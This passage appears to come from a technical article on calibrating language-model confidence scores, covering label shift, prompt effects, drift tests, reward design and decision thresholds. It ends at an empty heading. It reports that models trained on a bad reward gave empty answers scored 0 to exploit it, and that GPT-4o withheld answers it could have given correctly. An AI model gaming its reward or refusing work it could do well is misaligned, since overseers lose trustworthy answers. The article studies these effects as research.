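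Suppose base accuracy in the example falls to 45%. Under label shift, about 54% of the new answers would have a raw score of 0.9, and the converted scores should fall from 0.75 to 0.63 and from 0.35 to 0.23. But the new set might contain more questions of the kind that the system already scores at 0.3, with accuracy at each score unchanged. Then only 25% of the answers would have a raw score of 0.9, and the converted scores of 0.75 and 0.35 would still be right. Lowering them would count the extra difficulty twice, because the larger share of 0.3 scores already accounts for it.

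The share of answers at each score therefore helps to show which case applies, and measuring it requires no grading. If the share at 0.9 stays at 60% while accuracy falls, neither explanation fits. The model's scores haven't adjusted to the harder questions, as in the hard-easy effect, and only grading new answers can show how often answers at each score are now correct.

Fedorova and colleagues fitted maps on one question set and applied them unchanged to another. The maps often transferred badly when base accuracy differed a lot between the two sets. When one map was used for all answers, the converted scores had a worse Brier score than the raw ones in 5 of 12 pairings. All five involved PopQA, on which Qwen3-8B was right only 21% of the time, compared with 83% on MMLU. The MMLU map had a Brier score of 0.46 on PopQA, while the raw scores had 0.38. Giving every answer a score of 0.21 would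 have achieved 0.17, so even a rough estimate of PopQA's base accuracy would have been more useful than the MMLU map.

Corrections based on reasoning transferred better and improved on the raw scores in 11 of the 12 pairings. Hesitation probably means much the same thing across subjects, whereas a topic group from one question set may have no counterpart in another.

You can also estimate the new base accuracy without grades. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, recommend an older algorithm by Saerens and colleagues, provided the probabilities are calibrated first. The algorithm averages the converted scores of the new answers, treats the average as the new base accuracy, corrects the scores with it, and repeats. If 48.5% of the new answers in the example have a score of 0.9, the estimate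 moves from 59% to 54%, then to 50%, and eventually settles at 30%.

This estimate depends on the accuracy of the original map, whose shares, 45/59 and 15/41, come from 100 graded answers. Sampling error in those shares alone gives the 30% a standard error of about 14 points, however many ungraded answers are available. Grading 11 randomly chosen new answers would be about as precise and wouldn't depend on the label-shift assumption. A newer method, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), starts from the items with the highest scores and relies on nearly all of them being correct. That is risky for a model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was often wrong at its highest score in Dai and Wang's tests.

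### How the prompt changes the scores

Changing the prompt can change both accuracy and confidence scores, even when the questions and model stay the same. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five prompts for each task. One prompt put the instruction and the list of labels before the text and asked for the answer after it, while others kept the instruction next to the question.

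Moving the instruction lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points for all five main models on both short-text classification tasks. Llama-3.2-3B sorted 74.7% of news items correctly with the instruction nearby and 27.6% with it moved. If label shift held, a converted score of 0.90 under the first arrangement would mean only about a 0.54 probability of a correct answer under the second. On two sets of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same change shifted accuracy by at most about 6 points in either direction.

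The prompt also affected whether the model gave a readable score. With one prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score for only 0.2% of its answers about the sentiment of a sentence, compared with 94% to 99% with three other prompts. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised this to 32%. If software drops answers without a readable score, the remaining answers may not be representative, and a map fitted on them may not suit the dropped ones.

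Overconfidence was more stable. On MMLU-Pro, the five models were right 16% to 29% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. They were still overconfident when asked for a percentage, although the size of the gap changed.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, used prompt sensitivity by sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question. They took six answers from GPT-3.5 to each TriviaQA question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The AUROC of this measure was 0.790 when all six answers came from one wording and 0.849 when each came from a different paraphrase, with no loss of accuracy. Twelve answers to a single wording reached only 0.835, so varying the wording helped more than doubling the number of samples.

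Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC measures only discrimination, so scores from paraphrases still need a map.

The effect also depended on post-training. Spreading the 12 answers to each TriviaQA question over six paraphrases of it raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. All three models are old, and the benefit may be larger or smaller for current ones.

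### Which changes call for a new map?

Any change that can alter the scores or the accuracy is a reason to check the map. A new model version, a new prompt for the answer or for the confidence score, or a new language or kind of task requires new graded answers before anyone relies on the converted scores.

**Model.** A map describes one model's behaviour, which further training can change. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reused a separately trained confidence predictor as a language model's training continued. Under one training method, the predictor improved both ECE and AUROC at all three stages tested. It was less consistent at later stages of another method, which taught the model to reason about its own confidence. An old map may therefore still be accurate after a small update, but the only way to know is to test it.

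A score also depends on the code that calculates it. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the probability of the chosen answer letter with the same probability divided by the total for all valid letters. Switching between them changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when both versions used the same rule to identify the model's answer. A map from score to probability fitted on one version doesn't apply to the other.

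**Language.** *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight model families in over 100 languages. LLaMA3 was well calibrated only in English, so a map from its scores to probabilities fitted on English would be misleading in other languages. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Some methods transfer better between languages than others. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested its method on mathematics problems in languages not used to fit it, and found an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities.

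A correction to confidence scores learned on one question set is safer to use on a similar set than on a very different one. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a learned correction transferred fairly well between TriviaQA and SciQ but less well to or from PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. Corrections learned on a different question set still lowered the ECE by about 14 points on average, though they were weaker than corrections fitted on the same set.

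The form of the input can change what a score means. When Khan and Misri converted their model's questions to capital letters, accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.170 to 0.260. A calibration map fitted on normal text reduced the ECE on the capitalised questions to 0.169, while a map fitted on capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. The old map therefore gave 63% of the improvement that a new one gave.

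### Noticing drift with few graded answers

The easiest check is to compare the distribution of new scores with the distribution when the map was fitted. A large change, such as a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of answers scored 0.9, is a reason to investigate. But this check cannot detect the most dangerous kind of drift, in which accuracy falls while the scores stay the same.

Detecting that requires a regular random sample of graded answers. With a small sample, it is better to pool all the scores than to test each one separately. Add up the converted probabilities to get the expected number of correct answers, then compare this with the actual number. If the map is still right, the standard deviation of the difference is

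√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the converted probability for answer i.

For example, 30 answers at 0.75 and 20 at 0.35 should include 30 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.35 = 29.5 correct ones, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Fewer than 24 or more than 35 would be a warning. A sample of 50 would almost always reveal the fall in base accuracy from 59% to 30% discussed above. An 80% chance of detecting accuracy 10 points below the converted scores would require about 160 graded answers. This test can miss errors that cancel out, so the most important group of answers, such as medical questions or those with high scores, should have its own sample.

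Automatic grading can make the sample larger. Lee and colleagues assume that the grader accepts the same share of correct answers and rejects the same share of wrong ones even when true accuracy changes. Under that assumption, the earlier correction for grading errors still works. A shortcut based on the share of accepted answers that are correct would fail, because that share depends on true accuracy. With the lenient grader from the earlier example, it is 81% when true accuracy is 59%, but only 56% when true accuracy is 30%.

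The grader may also cause an apparent fall in accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering science questions, their software marked 10% to 20% of the answers correct, because it looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. A rule that searched the text for the letter marked 47% to 71% of the same replies correct.

Once drift is clear, a new map fitted on a few dozen answers could still be worse than the old one. Dey and colleagues propose a test in the form of a bet. It starts with a value of 1 and uses new graded answers that played no part in fitting either map. Each answer multiplies the value by

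1 − b × D / B,

where D is the new map's squared error on that answer minus the old map's, B is the largest difference possible, and b is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The value grows when the new map does better. If the developer fixes the maps, the bet and the number of answers in advance, and adopts the new map only if the final value is at least 20, the chance of adopting a map that is no better is at most 5%.

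This protection requires more graded answers than the warning did. If base accuracy falls from 59% to 30% and the new map gives the correct values of 0.47 and 0.14, a bet of 0.5 typically reaches 20 after about 85 graded answers. In trials by Dey and colleagues, the test led to adopting a map that did better on separate answers in 43% of cases, compared with 15% for an older statistical method.

To fit an isotonic map without grades for the new questions, Dey and colleagues suggest training a separate predictor of correctness on the old graded answers. They apply it to ungraded answers to the new questions and fit the map to its predictions. The predictor can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors average out at each score. If it consistently overestimates correctness on the new questions, the map will too, and adding more ungraded answers won't fix this. Dey and colleagues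 therefore still use graded answers from the new questions to decide whether to adopt the map.

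## Can a model be trained to state the probability itself?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy on questions like those in the training set. The scores usually improve on other questions too, but in most of the tests below they were still off by 10 to 25 percentage points on average. Most of these tests used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the same training would work on the largest models.

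### Why a reward for correct answers ignores doubt

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, software gives each answer a reward, and the training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, its expected reward is

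p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

whatever confidence score the model writes beside it. A score of 0.3 earns as much as a score of 0.99, so the reward does nothing to correct either. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add that declining to answer earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help.

Training Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence was 0.37. This equals the share of wrong answers, so nearly every score must have been close to 1. The AUROC was 0.50, so the scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

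### Why squared error favours the true chance

Suppose the model states a score s for an answer that has a chance p of being correct. The squared error is (1 − s)² if the answer is correct and s² if it is wrong, so on average it is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p − 2ps + s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on s. The term before it is zero when s = p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is smallest when the model states the true chance.

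For an answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct, the two reports compare as follows:

- stating 0.3 costs 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 on average
- stating 0.9 costs 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57 on average

The difference, 0.36, is the square of 0.6, the amount by which the second score is too high. Applying the penalty doesn't require knowing p, because each answer is graded 1 or 0, and the average penalty over many answers is lowest when the score matches p.

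Statisticians call a penalty with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The absolute difference between score and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. With p = 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while stating 0 gives only 0.30. Training on absolute error would therefore push scores towards 0 or 1.

### Scoring the confidence tokens

Squared error can train a model without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then write its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Just before writing the number, the model gives each of the 101 candidates a probability qᵢ. The loss is the squared error of each candidate, weighted by that probability:

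loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the model writes "90" with probability 0.8 and "30" with probability 0.2. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.666, and training shifts probability from "90" to "30". The loss for a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.106, and training then shifts probability from "30" to "90". For answers with a 0.3 chance of being correct, the average loss is 0.57 for "90" and 0.21 for "30", so the loss is lowest when all the probability is on "30". In general, it is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to the true chance.

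Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each, which took about four minutes on four GPUs. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other question sets, covering trivia, school mathematics, multi-step yes/no questions and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | Average ECE, other sets | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 36.2% → 33.2% |
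| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 31.6% → 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 29.0% → 28.6% |

Over all 15 combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 5.4.

Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it had trained on. The proof shows which score has the lowest expected loss, but a training run may stop far from that score. Calibration also depends on the training questions. Llama's ECE on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, was 0.075 when Li and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and 0.128 when they trained it on HotpotQA. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231 after the GSM8K training and 0.041 after the HotpotQA training.

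The method can also train one model to score another's answers. A Llama model trained on GPT-4o's answers scored them with an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues put the squared error into the reinforcement learning reward:

reward = y − (s − y)².

A correct answer with a score of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a score of 0.9 but only −0.01 with a score of 0.1. The first term doesn't depend on s, so the best score is still the true chance p. With that score, the expected reward is

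p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model earns most by giving the answer that is most likely to be correct.

The correctness term is essential. Without it, an answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct would receive an average reward of −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a score of 0 would receive a reward of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained their 63%-accurate model on the squared error alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a score of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

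*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards have this loophole. A squared-error penalty avoids it if its weight is no more than 1. With a weight of 2, the average reward for the answer with a 0.3 chance would be 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so the model would again do better by being wrong on purpose. The logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, has the loophole at any weight because the penalty has no upper limit.

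Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic version on a guessing game in which the model could decline to guess. The model declined almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% for the squared-error version. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not cause this collapse, though its accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Tan and colleagues, however, found models exploiting unsafe rewards on some questions in ordinary datasets.

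For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each of 20,000 HotpotQA questions, so that some were much harder than others. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score. The table compares training on correctness alone with training on the combined reward.

| Model | Training questions | ECE, similar questions | Average ECE, other sets | Accuracy, similar questions |
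|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 72.9% → 72.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.20 | 61.7% → 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 62.7% → 61.8% |

On the 1,000 questions in the HotpotQA test, even perfectly calibrated scores would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the scores in the first row weren't just a constant near the model's accuracy.

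Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when prompted to skip the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

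In one variant, Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, then applied the reinforcement learning on mathematics. The extra step lowered the ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

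### Making agreement track correctness

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train sampling agreement instead of a written number. The model answers each question eight times. If a is the share of the other seven answers that have the same meaning as a given answer, the reward is

1 + λa for a correct answer, and λ(1 − a) for a wrong one.

The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose three of the eight answers are correct, four repeat the same mistake and one makes a different mistake. With λ = 1, each correct answer earns 1 + 2/7 = 1.29, each repeated mistake earns 1 − 3/7 = 0.57, and the different mistake earns 1. Training therefore makes correct answers more common and wrong answers less likely to repeat the same mistake.

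The confidence score comes from 16 new answers. It is e^(−H), where H, the entropy of the meanings, measures how widely the answers spread among them. The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 1/k if they divide evenly among k meanings. For the eight answers above, it would be 0.38.

Yu and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the supporting paragraphs. The other datasets in the table, TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open, contain trivia and questions people typed into search engines.

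| Model | Training | ECE, HotpotQA | Average ECE, other sets | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 0.295 | 0.132 | 18.8% |
| | Correctness only | 0.257 | 0.162 | 30.8% |
| | Correctness and agreement | 0.098 | 0.111 | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 0.305 | 0.244 | 23.6% |
| | Correctness only | 0.301 | 0.243 | 25.5% |
| | Correctness and agreement | 0.115 | 0.109 | 24.4% |
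| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | None | 0.256 | 0.182 | 24.6% |
| | Correctness only | 0.253 | 0.190 | 30.7% |
| | Correctness and agreement | 0.097 | 0.141 | 29.8% |

Adding the agreement term lowered HotpotQA accuracy by 1 to 4 points compared with rewarding correctness alone. One reason may be that late in training, when λ is 1.2, an answer that matches no other answer gets a higher reward if it is wrong (1.2) than if it is correct (1).

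Yu and colleagues also trained the same models with Damani and colleagues' reward. Averaged over all four question sets, ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 with that reward and 0.11 to 0.13 with the agreement reward. However, the agreement score had an advantage because it was based on 16 answers per question, while the stated score came from one.

Unlike squared error, this reward doesn't have its maximum where the score equals the chance of being correct. Say that a model's favourite answer has a chance p of being correct, that the model gives it a share a of the time, and that its other answers are all different and all wrong. With λ = 1, the average reward works out to

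1 + (2p − 1)a².

If p is 0.7, this is highest when the model always gives its most common answer, which would then score 1 despite having a 0.7 chance of being correct. If p is 0.3, it is highest when the model never gives that answer. The lower ECEs are therefore an experimental result that isn't guaranteed, and longer training could in principle make the scores too extreme.

### What trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions

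All three methods worked less well on questions that differed from their training questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated why in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the correct option. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different topics or categories than the training questions.

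Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a predictor that used the adjusted network's internal state had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Part of this gain may come from using an internal predictor instead of a written number.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly. Consistency and accuracy usually rise together, but a model that reliably picks the same wrong option has high consistency and low accuracy. For example, a model that gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among three others has a consistency of about 0.82 and an accuracy of about 0.02.

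On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics absent from its training, they had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The model gave high scores to many wrong answers that it gave consistently, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from blind guessing.

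The same pattern appeared in most of the ten models. After training on arithmetic, the models' predictions tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but tracked consistency instead on science and medicine. Predictions for individual questions moved closer to consistency the farther those questions were from the training questions.

A likely explanation is that a model can learn from grades which kinds of problems it does badly on, but this helps only with similar problems. On other problems, it has to rely on how strongly it favours an answer, and it may favour a false answer as strongly as a true one. On unfamiliar questions, a trained score therefore shares the main weakness of sampling agreement. The experiment used only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, so models that can check their work may behave differently.

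Another gap is that existing calibration rewards concern a single answer, while a user of an AI agent wants to know whether it will eventually complete a task with many steps (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, 2026).

### When a model almost never writes a low score

Reinforcement learning can reward only the scores that a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected answers to mathematics problems, with confidence scores, from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the scores were below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high scores.

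This slows learning because the push towards a particular score is proportional to how often the model already writes it:

push = probability of the score × (its expected reward − the average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct, and a model gives it a score of 0.9 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the other 1%. The expected reward is −0.57 for writing 0.9 and −0.21 for writing 0.3, leaving out the correctness term, which is the same for both. The push towards 0.3 is the probability of writing 0.3 times the difference between its expected reward and the average, which is 0.01 × (−0.21 + 0.566) ≈ 0.0036. If the model wrote each score half the time, the push would be 0.5 × (−0.21 + 0.39) = 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

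After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B still gave most answers one of a few high scores. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath problems than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The loss in *ConfTuner* produces a push of the same form. This might explain why Qwen2.5-7B improved so little there, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

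Wang and colleagues add a preparatory step. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target score for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's grade, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They train the model on equal numbers of answers at each target, so that it learns to write low scores. They train it to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is correct.

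These targets average 0.6, the question's true success rate, but they aren't calibrated for individual answers, because every answer with a target of 0.8 in this example is correct. The reinforcement learning that follows can fix this. Adding the extra step before training on Damani and colleagues' reward lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight other sets. Accuracy rose by almost 2 points on both groups of sets. The step also improved calibration with the four other rewards that Wang and colleagues tested.

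Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two tokens, H and L, and define the score as P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)), much like P(True), instead of having the model write a number. Training adjusts this ratio directly by squared error, so the model doesn't first have to produce a useful score in its text. The resulting scores spread across the full range, whereas those from methods that train a written number still clustered on a few values.

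### A preregistered failure and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained a model to state its confidence using examples that contained almost no low scores. Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target score by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli followed a preregistered plan and kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct.

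Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model could fit them by writing 95% every time. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The result counted as a failure under the rules fixed in advance.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order reached only 0.501, so the gain depended on matching the targets to the right questions. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers can't fully explain the drop, because the first attempt excluded them and accuracy fell just as much.

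The rescued model almost always gave a score of 5% or 95%. Answers scored 5% were correct 22.3% of the time, and those scored 95% were correct 77.1% of the time. The two scores were therefore off by 17 and 18 points, although the average score was close to the overall accuracy. A predictor fitted to the original model's hidden states had separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, without changing the model's answers.

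### Does a trained score still need a calibration map?

A well-trained model may not need a map on questions like those in its training set. After training on the combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B's HotpotQA scores had an ECE of 0.03, so a map fitted to them would have had almost nothing to correct and could have added noise. A developer still has to grade a sample of answers to find out whether the training worked, since Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 after training on the same reward.

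Other kinds of question do need a map from scores to probabilities, fitted on graded answers to questions of the same kind. Cacioli's scores are easy to convert, because the map would only need to change 0.05 to 0.22 and 0.95 to 0.77.

If calibration is the only goal, fitting a classifier to graded answers can work as well as training the model. Yu and colleagues fitted one that predicts correctness from the similarity of the sampled answers. On the untrained Llama model, it lowered the average ECE to 0.029, compared with 0.031 after training with the agreement reward. Training did help Qwen, lowering its ECE from 0.115 to 0.061.

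Training also improved discrimination, which a strictly increasing map can't change. With the same classifier, the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.79 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.82 for Qwen. But a separate predictor can sometimes discriminate better too. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of the model rewarded only for correctness. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.10, the same as that of the model trained with the combined reward, and its AUROC was higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.67. When both were trained on HotpotQA and tested on other subjects, the combined-reward model had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.58.

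## How should a given score affect a decision?

Whether a score is high enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that using a correct answer gains 1, using a wrong one costs c, and ignoring the answer gains nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, using it gains on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

This is positive when

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold for using an answer is 4/5 = 0.8. More generally, if the harm is c times the good, an answer is worth using when the odds that it is correct are better than c to 1.

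The rule applies to probabilities, and a raw score may not be one. If answers scored 0.9 were correct 90% of the time, using one would gain 0.5 on average (0.9 − 0.1 × 4). In the 100-answer example, only 75% of the answers scored 0.9 were correct, so using one loses 0.25 on average (0.75 − 0.25 × 4).

People often can't say exactly how much harm a mistake would do, but they can use the probability to work out how much harm would be acceptable. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so the answer is worth using if a mistake does less than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The 60 graded answers behind the 0.75 are compatible with a true rate of 63% to 84%, or odds between about 1.7 to 1 and 5.3 to 1. These answers are clearly worth using if a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and clearly not worth using if it does nine times as much. If it does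 four times as much, you would need more graded answers to be sure.

### Cheap leads and expensive mistakes

An answer that is too doubtful to use may still be worth checking. Suppose a check costs k and reliably shows whether the answer is correct, and we use the answer only if it passes. The average gain is then p − k, so the check is worth making when p is greater than k. It is better than using the answer unchecked when the expected loss from mistakes, (1 − p) × c, is greater than k. With c = 4 and k = 0.1, the best choice is to

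- ignore answers with a probability below 0.1
- check those between 0.1 and 0.975
- use those above 0.975 without checking.

An answer with a 0.3 probability of being correct would lose 2.5 on average if we used it unchecked, but would gain 0.2 if we checked it first. For example, a model might suggest a cause for a software fault and have a 0.3 chance of being right. If testing the suggestion takes five minutes and finding the cause saves an hour, testing saves 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 13 minutes on average.

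An answer with a 0.9 probability of being correct gains 0.5 on average if used unchecked and 0.8 if checked first, so 0.9 is too low to justify skipping an easy check. If no check is possible and a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, as might be true of a drug dose, even 0.98 is too low to justify using the answer.

### Ten steps at 0.9

A score of 0.9 may also be too low when the answer is one step of a longer task. A task that needs ten independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of being correct, succeeds only about 35% of the time. For the task to succeed 90% of the time, each step would need a probability of about 0.99. The threshold should therefore apply to the whole task, because with c = 4 every 0.9 step passes the threshold of 0.8 but the task does not.

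Steps are rarely independent. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.99 chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 0.81 chance. The average chance of success at a single step is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten succeed is now about 51%, because the mistakes are concentrated in the hard tasks. If the same 10% of tasks went wrong at every step, 90% would succeed. If instead every task contained exactly one mistake, equally likely to fall at any of the ten steps, each step would still be right 90% of the time, but no task would succeed.

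If each score is the probability that a step is correct *given that all the earlier steps were*, multiplying the scores gives the exact probability that every step is correct, even when the steps depend on each other. Developers can estimate these probabilities by grading each step only in runs with no earlier mistake. Grading every step in every run usually gives a lower figure, because an early mistake tends to make later steps wrong too.

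Catching mistakes along the way makes the whole task much more likely to succeed. If each step has a 0.9 chance of being right, a check catches every wrong step, and the model can retry once with the same chance, then each step succeeds 99% of the time and a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller if the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Telling a model the threshold

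Instead of reading a score and applying a threshold, a developer can put the threshold in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose doing this in tests of language models. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would cost

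t / (1 − t) points.

Solving the threshold rule for the penalty gives t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence target. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above 0.67.

A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers in effect sets a confidence target of 0, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. They use the term *behavioral calibration* for answering when the chance of being correct is above the target and declining otherwise, whatever the target. The model doesn't have to write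 a number, and testers can check its behaviour by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different targets.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models a similar rule, without the points, for 1,000 four-option factual questions. They told the model to answer only if it was more than T% confident and otherwise to ask for help, with T ranging from 0 to 100. They measured confidence separately, from temperature-scaled token probabilities, and fitted a curve to the model's decisions.

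GPT-4o was too cautious. According to the curve, when its confidence was 80%, it withheld half its answers at a threshold of 46%, where the rule called for answering every time, and about three-quarters at a threshold of 80%. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since the prompt described the helper as a model that knew all the correct answers. Gemma 3 27B was not cautious enough. With the same prompt, it withheld fewer than 5% of its answers until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had to reword the prompt.

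In another part of the experiment, GPT-4o could decline to answer but was given no numerical threshold. Without that option, it had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With it, GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined the other 56.6%. Declining this often earns more points than always answering only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 times what a correct answer gains. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the model loses an average of 0.24 points per question, compared with 0.82 if it always answers and none if it never answers.

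Of the answers it did give, 69.1% were correct, not much higher than before. The prompt may have contributed, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. But the researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities. If software had kept the same number of answers by taking those with the highest scores, more than 90% of them would have been correct, assuming that the reported AUROC is right and that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow roughly bell-shaped curves. Applying a tested threshold in software is therefore safer than relying on the model to follow one.

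### Rejecting the lowest scores

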